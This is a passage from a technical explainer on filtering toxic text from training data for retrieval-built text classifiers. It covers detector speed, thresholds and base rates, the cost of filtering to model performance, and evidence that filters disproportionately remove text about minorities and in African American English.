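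Agreement with another detector is also a poor test of quality. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a toxicity classifier on 320,000 of Jigsaw's comments and evaluated it by its correlation with Perspective on 50,000 web documents. A high correlation would show that the classifier closely reproduced Perspective's scores, including its mistakes.

Two students read 500 sentences from the 2026 audit and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrail models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the detectors disagreed, so these percentages don't estimate the false alarm rate in a corpus. The students also weighed the harm of removing each sentence against the harm of keeping it, which is different from judging whether it is toxic. Agreement between the two students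 (a kappa of 0.46) was lower than agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

### A two-stage detector

Language models can use context, but running one on every document is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes to rate 100,000 texts with Llama 3.1 and five minutes with Celadon. At those rates, 16 million texts of similar length would take about 23 days with Llama and 13 hours with Celadon.

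A two-stage detector saves time by sending only the doubtful cases to the language model. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), scores each text with Detoxify and looks at the highest of its six category scores. It accepts the text if that score is below 0.1 and rejects it if the score is above 0.5. A language model can then decide on everything in between. Suppose the scores of 100,000 passages fall as follows:

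| Highest Detoxify score | Passages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 95,000 | keep |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,000 | language model decides |
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | remove |

If the first stage is as fast as Celadon and the second as fast as Llama, the job takes 5 + 0.04 × 205 minutes, or about 13 minutes instead of 205.

The saving depends on the faster classifier being right when it gives an extreme score. Detoxify might give the councilman's apology 0.7 because of the slur, and the detector would then delete it. It might give the remark about the waiter 0.03, and the detector would keep it. The language model could have judged both sentences correctly, but the detector wouldn't send it either one.

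It would help to send high-scoring passages to the language model as well, which in this example adds only 1,000 passages and two minutes. It would also help to send every passage that contains an identity term, whatever its score. The remark about the waiter would then go to the language model because it contains the word "immigrant".

ReGen's selected training set is small enough to make the first stage unnecessary, since Llama would take about 12 minutes to classify all 6,000 passages of a two-class sentiment task. A fast classifier is mainly useful for cleaning the general corpus before retrieval.

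### Polite bias

The table shows what each kind of detector would probably do with the three test sentences. These are predictions based on how the detectors work, not measured results.

| Detector | Quoted slur | Polite stereotype | Angry review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | flags it, if the slur is listed | misses it | flags it, if "damn" or "idiots" is listed |
| Blocked sites | keeps it | misses it | keeps it |
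| FastText, Detoxify or Perspective | probably flags it | probably misses it | probably flags it |
| Celadon, acting on a score of 1 or 2 | probably keeps it | may flag it | probably keeps it |
| Guardrail model with its standard policy | uncertain | probably misses it | probably keeps it |
| Language model asked about stereotypes | probably keeps it | probably flags it | keeps it |

Toxicity detectors perform poorly here because the slur and the insults they respond to are in the two texts worth keeping, while the stereotype contains no offensive word. A threshold low enough to remove the remark about the waiter would also remove many harmless passages.

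In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) measured the problem for a stronger kind of polite hostility. They collected hateful posts and identified each post's target and position. They then used language models to work backward from that position to a widely shared belief and a factual-sounding claim that together lead the reader to it. In one example, the belief is that groups that increase crime harm the community, and the claim is that a certain group increases crime in the town. The text never states the conclusion that the group should be expelled.

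The benchmark has 4,745 such texts about 28 groups. Hate-speech classifiers, general language models and guardrail models all did worse on them than on openly hostile text. Part of this drop is due to the benchmark's design, since it only included texts that had passed a safety filter. Still, the result shows that replacing an old classifier with a language model doesn't by itself solve the problem.

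Detection improved significantly when Su and colleagues supplied the missing steps of the argument. Web pages don't come with these steps, but a developer could ask the judge to write down what a passage implies about a group before giving a verdict. The instructions should define a stereotype and include examples of quotation and neutral reporting, so that the judge does not flag every mention of a group. The developer could use a small set of human-labeled passages to test whether the judge supplies the missing steps as well as the researchers did.

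Even a method that judged every passage correctly on its own would miss bias that exists only in how often a term appears under each label, as in the polite complaints that mention a restaurant owner's nationality. To find this bias, the developer still has to count identity terms under each label and read the passages for any term with a lopsided count. In the earlier example of 120 "bad" and 30 "great" passages, reading all 150 would take two and a half hours at a minute each.

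## Where to filter, where to set the threshold, and what the model loses

Developers must decide which text to run a detector on and how high a passage must score to be deleted. In ReGen, they could filter all 16 million documents in the general corpus or only the few thousand passages that may become training examples. Filtering the general corpus takes much more computation and is harder to check, but it is the only option that keeps toxic text out of the retriever's training.

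### Three places for a harm filter

The table compares the options for a news classifier with four topics and 3,000 training passages per topic. The times are based on the speed that Arnett and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 on one graphics processor.

| Text to filter | Passages to check | Time with Llama | What unfiltered text still affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus, before training the retriever | 16,000,000 | 23 days | the pretrained models |
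| Retrieved passages, in every round | up to 22,200 | 46 minutes | the pretrained models and the retriever |
| Final training set | up to 12,000 | 25 minutes | the pretrained models, the retriever, the search queries and the noise filter |

The figure of 22,200 follows from ReGen's search settings, which allow each topic up to 50, 500 and 5,000 passages in the three rounds.

Cleaning the general corpus makes sense for someone who plans to build many classifiers from it. Judging by the number of passages to score, it would become worthwhile after about 720 four-topic tasks. With a small classifier such as Celadon, which could score the whole corpus in 13 hours, it would become worthwhile after fewer than 20 tasks, but the detector would be weaker.

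The filter must also run early enough to keep toxic documents out of the retriever's training. ReGen trains its retriever on the corpus and then indexes the corpus for searching, so a filter placed between these steps only keeps toxic documents out of the search results. Anyone who filters before both steps and later changes the threshold has to repeat both. Training the retriever took Yu and colleagues 23 hours and indexing took 6, out of 38 hours for all their tasks.

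Filtering between rounds stops a hostile passage from becoming a search query. In the sentiment task, one passage from the first round can bring in 20 passages in the second and up to 400 in the third. If none are duplicates, they make up about 1 percent of the 40,000 passages a class can reach, so about 30 of the 3,000 passages in the final sample would come from that one passage. Not all 30 would be hostile, but a filter on the final set would have to catch each hostile one separately.

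The detector's mistakes multiply in the same way. If it deletes an angry but harmless review in the first round, up to 30 similar passages may be missing from the final set. The first round should therefore get the most accurate check available. It contains only 200 passages, whether the task has two sentiment classes or four news topics, and one person could read them all in under three and a half hours.

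Filtering the final set takes the least work, but it comes too late to affect the search. By then, ReGen has also used classifiers trained on the toxic passages to decide which labels look right. Filtering also shrinks the classes, unless the developer does it before drawing the random sample of 3,000. A news topic can have up to 5,000 passages at that point, so filtering first adds little work and leaves replacements for the passages removed. A small shortfall would probably not hurt overall accuracy, because Yu and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly while the training set was small, around 100 examples, and then leveled off.

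### How much harmless text a filter removes

Suppose that 2 percent of the 16 million documents are toxic. The detector has a recall of 80 percent, meaning that it catches 80 percent of the toxic documents, and it wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. It then removes

$$0.80 \times 320{,}000 = 256{,}000$$

toxic documents and

$$0.02 \times 15{,}680{,}000 = 313{,}600$$

harmless ones, or 569,600 in total. Only 45 percent of the removed documents are toxic. The filter misses 64,000 toxic documents, which make up 0.4 percent of the remaining corpus.

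The false positive rate looks low, but it applies to a group 49 times as large as the toxic one. For a toxic share $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of removed documents that are really toxic is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Lowering the score threshold at which the filter deletes a document raises both $r$ and $f$. The other two rows of the next table use assumed values for a higher and a lower threshold.

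| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Documents removed | Toxic share of removed text | Toxic share of remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.3% | 207,040 | 77% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 569,600 | 45% | 0.4% |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 1,872,000 | 16% | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 3 harmless documents for each additional toxic one, and lowering it from middle to low removes 26. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the harmless documents contain, since a developer can easily do without random product reviews but not without most of the crime reporting.

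The rarer toxic text is in a corpus, the smaller the share of removed documents that are toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 0.6 percent of C4 documents score at least 0.5 on Perspective API. If 0.6 percent of ReGen's corpus were toxic, only 19 percent of the documents removed at the middle threshold would be toxic.

The same percentages apply to a small training set with the same toxic share, but people can correct the mistakes in a set that size. The middle threshold would flag about 427 of 12,000 passages, and one person could read those in about seven hours and restore the harmless ones. At that rate, reading 569,600 documents would take more than four years of full-time work.

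A language model could recheck all the flagged documents in the corpus in about 20 hours at Llama's speed. Suppose it restores 90 percent of the harmless documents and 10 percent of the toxic ones. The filter then removes 261,760 documents, of which 88 percent are toxic, and the toxic share of the remaining corpus rises from 0.4 to 0.6 percent. For most purposes this is a good trade, because the corpus regains 282,240 harmless documents and only 25,600 toxic ones.

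### Thresholds that developers have chosen

The same threshold can remove very different shares of text in different projects. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, also filtered C4 with Perspective. When they removed documents scoring above 0.5, they lost 24 percent of their training data, forty times the 0.6 percent one would expect from Welbl and colleagues' figure. Their version of C4 still included pages with banned words, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. How each team scored long documents may also have mattered. Before adopting a published threshold, a developer should run it on a sample to see how much text it removes.

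Another method is to remove a fixed share of the text. For Apertus, a family of open language models from Switzerland, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025) trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest scores in each language. Most of the classifiers' training examples came from the passages that Arnett and colleagues had rated for bias and violence. Any passage with a total score above 0 counted as toxic.

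They also balanced the training data so that half the examples in each language were toxic. As with Perspective, the resulting scores tend to be too high for ordinary web text. A percentile threshold avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the documents. It also prevents a classifier from deleting more Polish text than French just because it generally gives Polish higher scores.

The disadvantage is that the filter removes 5 percent of the documents however many are toxic. If 2 percent are toxic, at least three in five of the deleted documents are harmless, even with a perfect ranking. If 8 percent are toxic, more than a third of the toxic documents stay in. Applied to each of ReGen's sources separately, the rule would delete 300,000 Wikipedia articles, probably far more than are toxic.

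The Apertus filter also covered less text than its description suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, two collections of educational web pages, because they considered selecting educational pages a sufficient filter. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first third of the larger model's training. Selecting for educational value may well exclude most abuse, but well-written hostile text could still get through.

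### What language models lose

Researchers have tested harm filters mostly on language models that generate text. All the experiments below used such models, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained three more on versions of C4 with every document above a certain Perspective score removed. They trained all four models for the same number of steps. To measure toxicity, they gave each model harmless beginnings of web sentences, generated 25 continuations of each beginning, and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5. They also measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

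| Removed documents scoring above | Documents left | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Human raters confirmed that filtering made the models' output less toxic. The models predicted harmless text almost as well as before until the filter had removed most of the corpus. Filtering mainly harmed their prediction of toxic text. Even the mildest filter made this much worse, accounting for 60 percent of the total increase in loss on the most toxic pages.

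The strictest filter harmed the model more broadly. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent, and the model's overall loss was close to that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. A toxicity classifier using the model's internal representations had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one using the unfiltered model's.

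The base-rate problem also affected the evaluation. Among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters found far fewer toxic ones than expected from the scores. After the strongest interventions, most of these were false alarms. Once a filter has removed most of the toxic text, what the same detector flags in the remainder is mostly mistakes, so a developer needs people or a different detector to judge how clean the result is.

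In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared a new training method with simpler filters. They trained four models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. One filter removed examples containing a banned word, and another removed those scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify. They replaced the removed examples with clean text so that every model had the same amount of training data.

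Without a filter, Pythia-1B produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 59 percent of prompts. That share fell to 45 percent with the word list and 36 percent with Detoxify. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.9 to 49.1 percent with Detoxify, and the other three models lost 1.0 to 1.2 points. These losses are much smaller than those under Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, which kept only 22 percent of the documents. The comparison suggests that a moderate filter does little harm to general performance if the developer replaces the lost text.

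However, Coalson and colleagues measured these abilities only on text with low toxicity scores, so their tests could not detect whether the model had become worse at understanding toxic language. The Detoxify result is also a best case, because the same detector filtered the data and graded the output. When they used a classifier trained to recognize implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite wording, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell less, from 56 to 41 percent.

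They also tried deleting examples by their estimated influence on toxic output instead of by their wording. An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The simplest version worked poorly because many of the highest-scoring documents were full of ordinary words and punctuation. Deleting up to a tenth of the examples lowered toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Deleting half lowered it by 33 percent, less than the Detoxify filter achieved on the same model, and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

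### Weaker detection after filtering

Longpre and colleagues' experiment is closer to how developers use an encoder like RoBERTa. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on filtered text, then fine-tuned them on labeled examples for particular tasks. Models pretrained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on that task. Models pretrained on text from an "inverse" filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, did best on every toxicity test.

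Filtering also affected question answering, which has nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed | Data left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the decline may be due to having less training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because performance improved when the inverse filter removed 8 percent of the data. The kind of text that a toxicity filter removes probably matters too. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as average, and a separate classifier rated them as better written than the least toxic ones. Books also combined good writing with strong language.

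These documents are long, so each has more chances to contain a sentence that triggers the detector, and deleting the whole document also removes a lot of harmless text. If a method trains on sentences or short passages, the developer can delete only the offending part instead.

The loss in detection matters most to someone building a classifier for abusive comments, and it is probably modest. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from another corpus. The books made up 7 percent of that corpus and were one of its most toxic parts. Scores on four tests of toxicity detection fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The 0.05 drop in F1 that Welbl and colleagues reported came from a much stricter filter. Neither result shows that a sentiment or news classifier would perform worse.

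### Should pretraining data include toxic text?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that including some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to control later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

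Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts internally. A network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

A pattern's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a small artificial network that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has learned from very little toxic text may confuse toxicity with something else.

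The Olmo results were consistent with this. Detection of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the outputs of individual parts of the network. Their average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than for the one trained without any.

The next table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of text generated in response to prompts about minority groups. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Preference training makes a model more likely to give some answers than others.

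| Method of control | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it when no control was applied, but less toxic under every control method, though the difference was small for prompting and for fine-tuning on example answers. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering reduced it considerably. Under steering, adding 4chan text helped most when it made up about 10 percent of the training data, and helped less beyond that.

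Li and colleagues call this a "definitive answer" on whether to filter pretraining data, which is too strong for results from one small model and one forum. They added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, whereas a filter removes whole documents, including their non-toxic text. The smallest amount they added, 5 percent, is also more than the toxic share of most of the corpora described earlier.

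Still, the result is a reason not to look for an encoder whose developers removed all abusive text, but it does not justify keeping such text in the selected training set. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of a toxic passage, whereas in ReGen's last step the passage comes with a label such as "negative", and the classifier learns to connect everything in it, including any group it mentions, with that label. ReGen also has no later control step, such as steering, that could use the better representation.

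In *KLUE*, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) separated the two kinds of data in this way several years earlier. KLUE is a set of eight Korean language tasks, including sorting news headlines by topic. For the task data, the researchers used separate detectors for gender bias and hate speech, and deleted sentences that scored at least 0.5 on the first or 0.9 on the second, thresholds they chose by hand. The detectors were trained on online reviews and worked well on similar text, but did poorly on formal news. For the headlines, the researchers therefore relied on annotators to report biased or hateful ones, which they then reviewed and discarded.

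Park and colleagues also pretrained their own models on 473 million sentences without filtering them for bias or hate speech. They considered it impossible to inspect that much text by hand, and thought such content depended too much on context to detect automatically. They also wanted the models to remain useful for recognizing and correcting harmful text. Language models have since made automatic detection easier, although using them on that much text is still expensive. The results of Longpre and colleagues and of Li and colleagues support keeping harmful text in pretraining data to help models recognize it. Park and colleagues did not test the effect of filtering their pretraining text.

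KLUE's division does not fit ReGen exactly, because ReGen uses the same corpus to train its retriever and to supply the classifier's training examples. The closest equivalent is to filter the retrieved passages but not the corpus. The retriever then keeps whatever associations it learned from toxic documents, and nobody has measured how much these affect the search.

### What a filter does to each class

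The overall removal rate doesn't show whether most of the deleted passages came from one class, which can be a serious problem. Negative reviews contain more swearing and insults than positive ones, so a filter might delete 12 percent of the 3,000 passages labeled "bad" and only 2 percent of the 3,000 labeled "great". The remaining 2,640 and 2,940 passages are still nearly balanced, but the deleted reviews are the angriest ones, so the classifier may do worse on angry reviews.

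In the same invented example, the word "damn" appears in 200 "bad" passages and 40 "great" ones (as in "damn good"), so it favors the negative label by 5 to 1. If the filter deletes 150 of the "bad" passages and 10 of the "great" ones, 50 and 30 remain, and the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1. The filter has removed most of the evidence that the word usually signals a complaint. Drawing 360 more passages from the unused search results would restore the size of the "bad" class but not its tone, because the replacements would have to pass the same filter.

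Filtering could remove reports of crime, war and terrorism from a news classifier's training data, because detectors often confuse them with threats or hate. In AG News, the class that ReGen searches for with the word "politics" also covers world news, including many such reports. If a filter deletes them but keeps sports stories, words such as "attack" and "shot" will appear mostly in stories about football and basketball. The classifier could then mistake a report of a shooting for sports news.

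An ordinary harm filter would delete most of the examples of abuse that an abuse classifier needs to learn from. The developer could instead apply the filter only to passages labeled harmless, where a high toxicity score may indicate a wrong label. Someone should still check the deletions, because the classifier also needs harmless passages that quote slurs or mention minorities.

To find problems like these, the developer should save a copy of the selected training set before filtering and compare it with the filtered version. The developer should check what share of passages was deleted from each class and each source, and which words changed most in frequency within a class. For product reviews, the developer can also compare star ratings. If one-star reviews make up 60 percent of the "bad" passages before filtering and 45 percent afterward, the filter is removing the strongest complaints.

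The developer should also read about 100 deleted passages from each class to check whether the deletions were justified. If 45 of 100 are toxic, the share among all deleted passages in that class is probably between 35 and 55 percent. Reading them also shows what triggered the detector. If most of the deleted reviews insult a product or its manufacturer, the developer can restore them and delete only passages with a high Detoxify score for identity attacks.

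## Text about minorities that filters remove by mistake

Deleting only passages with a high Detoxify score for identity attacks would spare reviews that insult a manufacturer, but it could remove harmless text by or about minorities. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, the model behind the original version of Detoxify, on African American English and standard American English. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios do not show how many harmless texts would exceed a deletion threshold, because 8.8 times a very low score can still be low. But they are a good reason to check what a filter deletes for each group.

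### Why harmless text gets high scores

People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) explains that this links identity terms to toxicity in the comments that detectors learn from. Suppose half of the training comments are toxic, but 300 of the 500 that contain "Muslim" are toxic. The detector can learn to treat the word as weak evidence of abuse, and then give a higher toxicity score to a notice about a Muslim school's open day.

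Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text more often when it contains a word that can be an insult than when it contains a neutral identity term. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a widely used set of labeled tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless tweets that contained a neutral identity term such as "gay" or "female", and 65 percent of those that contained a swear word unrelated to any group. For slurs, including reclaimed ones that members of a group use for themselves, the figure was 86 percent. That percentage is probably based on only about 14 tweets, because the annotators had labeled nearly every tweet containing a slur as toxic.

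A word list cannot distinguish harmless uses of a word from insulting ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives examples from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. One pairs "We fought hard for queer rights" with an insult containing the same word. In the original HateCheck study, four trained classifiers correctly classified only 18 to 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, unlike Zhou and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on tweets that were usually labelled toxic if they contained swearing.

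Newer detectors still have this problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guardrail models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones that resembled them.

### Dialect

Early evidence of bias against African American English comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled for abuse and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

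Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the first collection marked 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English (the varieties typical of white Americans). With the second collection, the shares wrongly marked as abusive were 26.0 percent for African American English and 4.5 percent for white-aligned English. Overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent). About three quarters of that collection was offensive, so a classifier that flagged too much could still be right most of the time.

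Annotators caused part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5 percent of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the wording of the tweets was the same, so the difference came from what the workers knew or thought about the author.

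Correcting a detector after training on such labels has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues tried several automatic methods, and the best reduced the false positive rate on African American English from 16.8 to 13.7 percent. Changing the labels worked slightly better, reducing the rate to 12.7 percent. They had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labeled tweets in white-aligned English and relabeled a tweet as harmless if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, which changed 954 labels. They warn against using this method outside an experiment, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect to label the data.

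The evidence on web pages is harder to interpret. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from a large web corpus. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove pages classified as African American English than pages classified as white-aligned English. But the model that classified the pages was trained on tweets and often fails on web text. Three native speakers read C4 pages that it rated at least 90 percent likely to be African American English, and found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of them. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. Some of the apparent bias against the dialect may therefore be filters correctly removing junk.

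### What C4's word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the banned-word list, which was first compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list removed 42 percent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect model as Deas and colleagues, so these figures are just as uncertain.

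Their results on content do not depend on that model. They grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race, religion or gender.

Dodge and colleagues then read samples of 50 removed documents. They found that 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true share for "gay" could be anywhere from about 24 to 50 percent. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to clean web text. However, most of the sampled documents mentioning these words were offensive or sexual, so restoring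 all such documents would also bring back offensive and sexual text.

### Removal rates by gender and origin

Outsiders usually have to run other filters to learn what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Many developers did not release their filtering code, and recent reports tended to describe the filters vaguely. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers but gives no details of either.

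The researchers then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They looked for people named in the documents and used Wikidata to group them by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group broadly covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

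| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText model | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter, similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
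| Quality filter, similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but it removed so little overall that women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. Some of the gap reflects what the sentences were about. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the full samples.

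The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more than women. The one based on OpenWebText raised women's share of mentions to 24.7 percent. Both quality filters kept most of the toxic text. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5 percent of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, and the OpenWebText filter kept 69.3 percent.

Differences in subject matter may explain some of this. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who created them, then ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher language model removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19 percent from legal sites. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for Eastern Asia. Pages from the most heavily filtered topics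 often consisted of product lists or had probably relied on pictures.

The experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier covers only people with Wikidata entries, who are mostly Western men. It leaves out private individuals and sentences that mention a group without naming anyone, which are more common in reviews.

### The 2026 audit of flagged sentences

In a later audit, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues searched for words that describe people's gender or origin, as well as names. The table shows how often each detector flagged sentences about cisgender people (those who are not transgender), transgender people, men and women. It omits HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

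| Detector | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's fastText model | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These percentages are so high because the comparison includes only sentences that triggered at least one of the audit's four filters. They are not the share of all sentences about transgender people that a filter would remove. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about transgender people, of which 100 trigger some filter, and 1,000 about cisgender people, of which 200 do. At the audit's rates, the C4 list would flag 77 sentences in the first group (7.7 percent) and 97 in the second (9.7 percent), so it would remove less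 of the text about transgender people. The audit shows that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 list and the guardrail models flag those about transgender people more often, but measuring over-removal requires counting the unflagged sentences too.

The regional results are weaker still, because fewer than 10,000 sentences were spread across 17 regions and seven regions had fewer than 50. The C4 list flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mentioned Central America, while Dolma's model flagged 8.1 percent. The 99.3 percent rate may come from many copies of a few pages, although the audit does not examine this.

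The two students who read 500 of the audit's more disputed sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of those flagged by a filter. One sentence they would have kept is from a review that calls a "baby dyke" and a Black drag queen the most compelling characters. Deleting it would remove a favorable example from a film-review classifier's training data.

### How deletions can change a classifier

If a filter deletes harmless passages about a group more readily than hostile ones, the hostile ones can become the majority. In an invented example, a sentiment training set contains 100 passages that mention a group. One detector, which reacts to individual words, deletes 36 harmless passages because they contain reclaimed slurs or words like "sex", but catches only the 8 hostile passages that are openly abusive. A second detector takes context into account.

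| Passages that mention the group | Before filtering | After the first detector | After the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, labeled "great" | 60 | 24 | 54 |
| Hostile, labeled "bad" | 40 | 32 | 10 |
| Share labeled "bad" | 40% | 57% | 16% |

Filtering with the first detector makes a mention of the group count as evidence for a bad review, whereas before it counted as evidence for a good one. In a simple classifier, this would raise the chance of a negative label for an otherwise evenly balanced review from 40 to 57 percent. A simple count of toxic text would miss this change and show only an improvement, because the detector does reduce the number of hostile passages. None of these studies trained a weakly supervised classifier on the filtered text, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

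Filtered text can also be unbalanced in milder ways. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of the filtered version of C4 that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2 percent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the balance depends on the choice of news sources as well as the filter.

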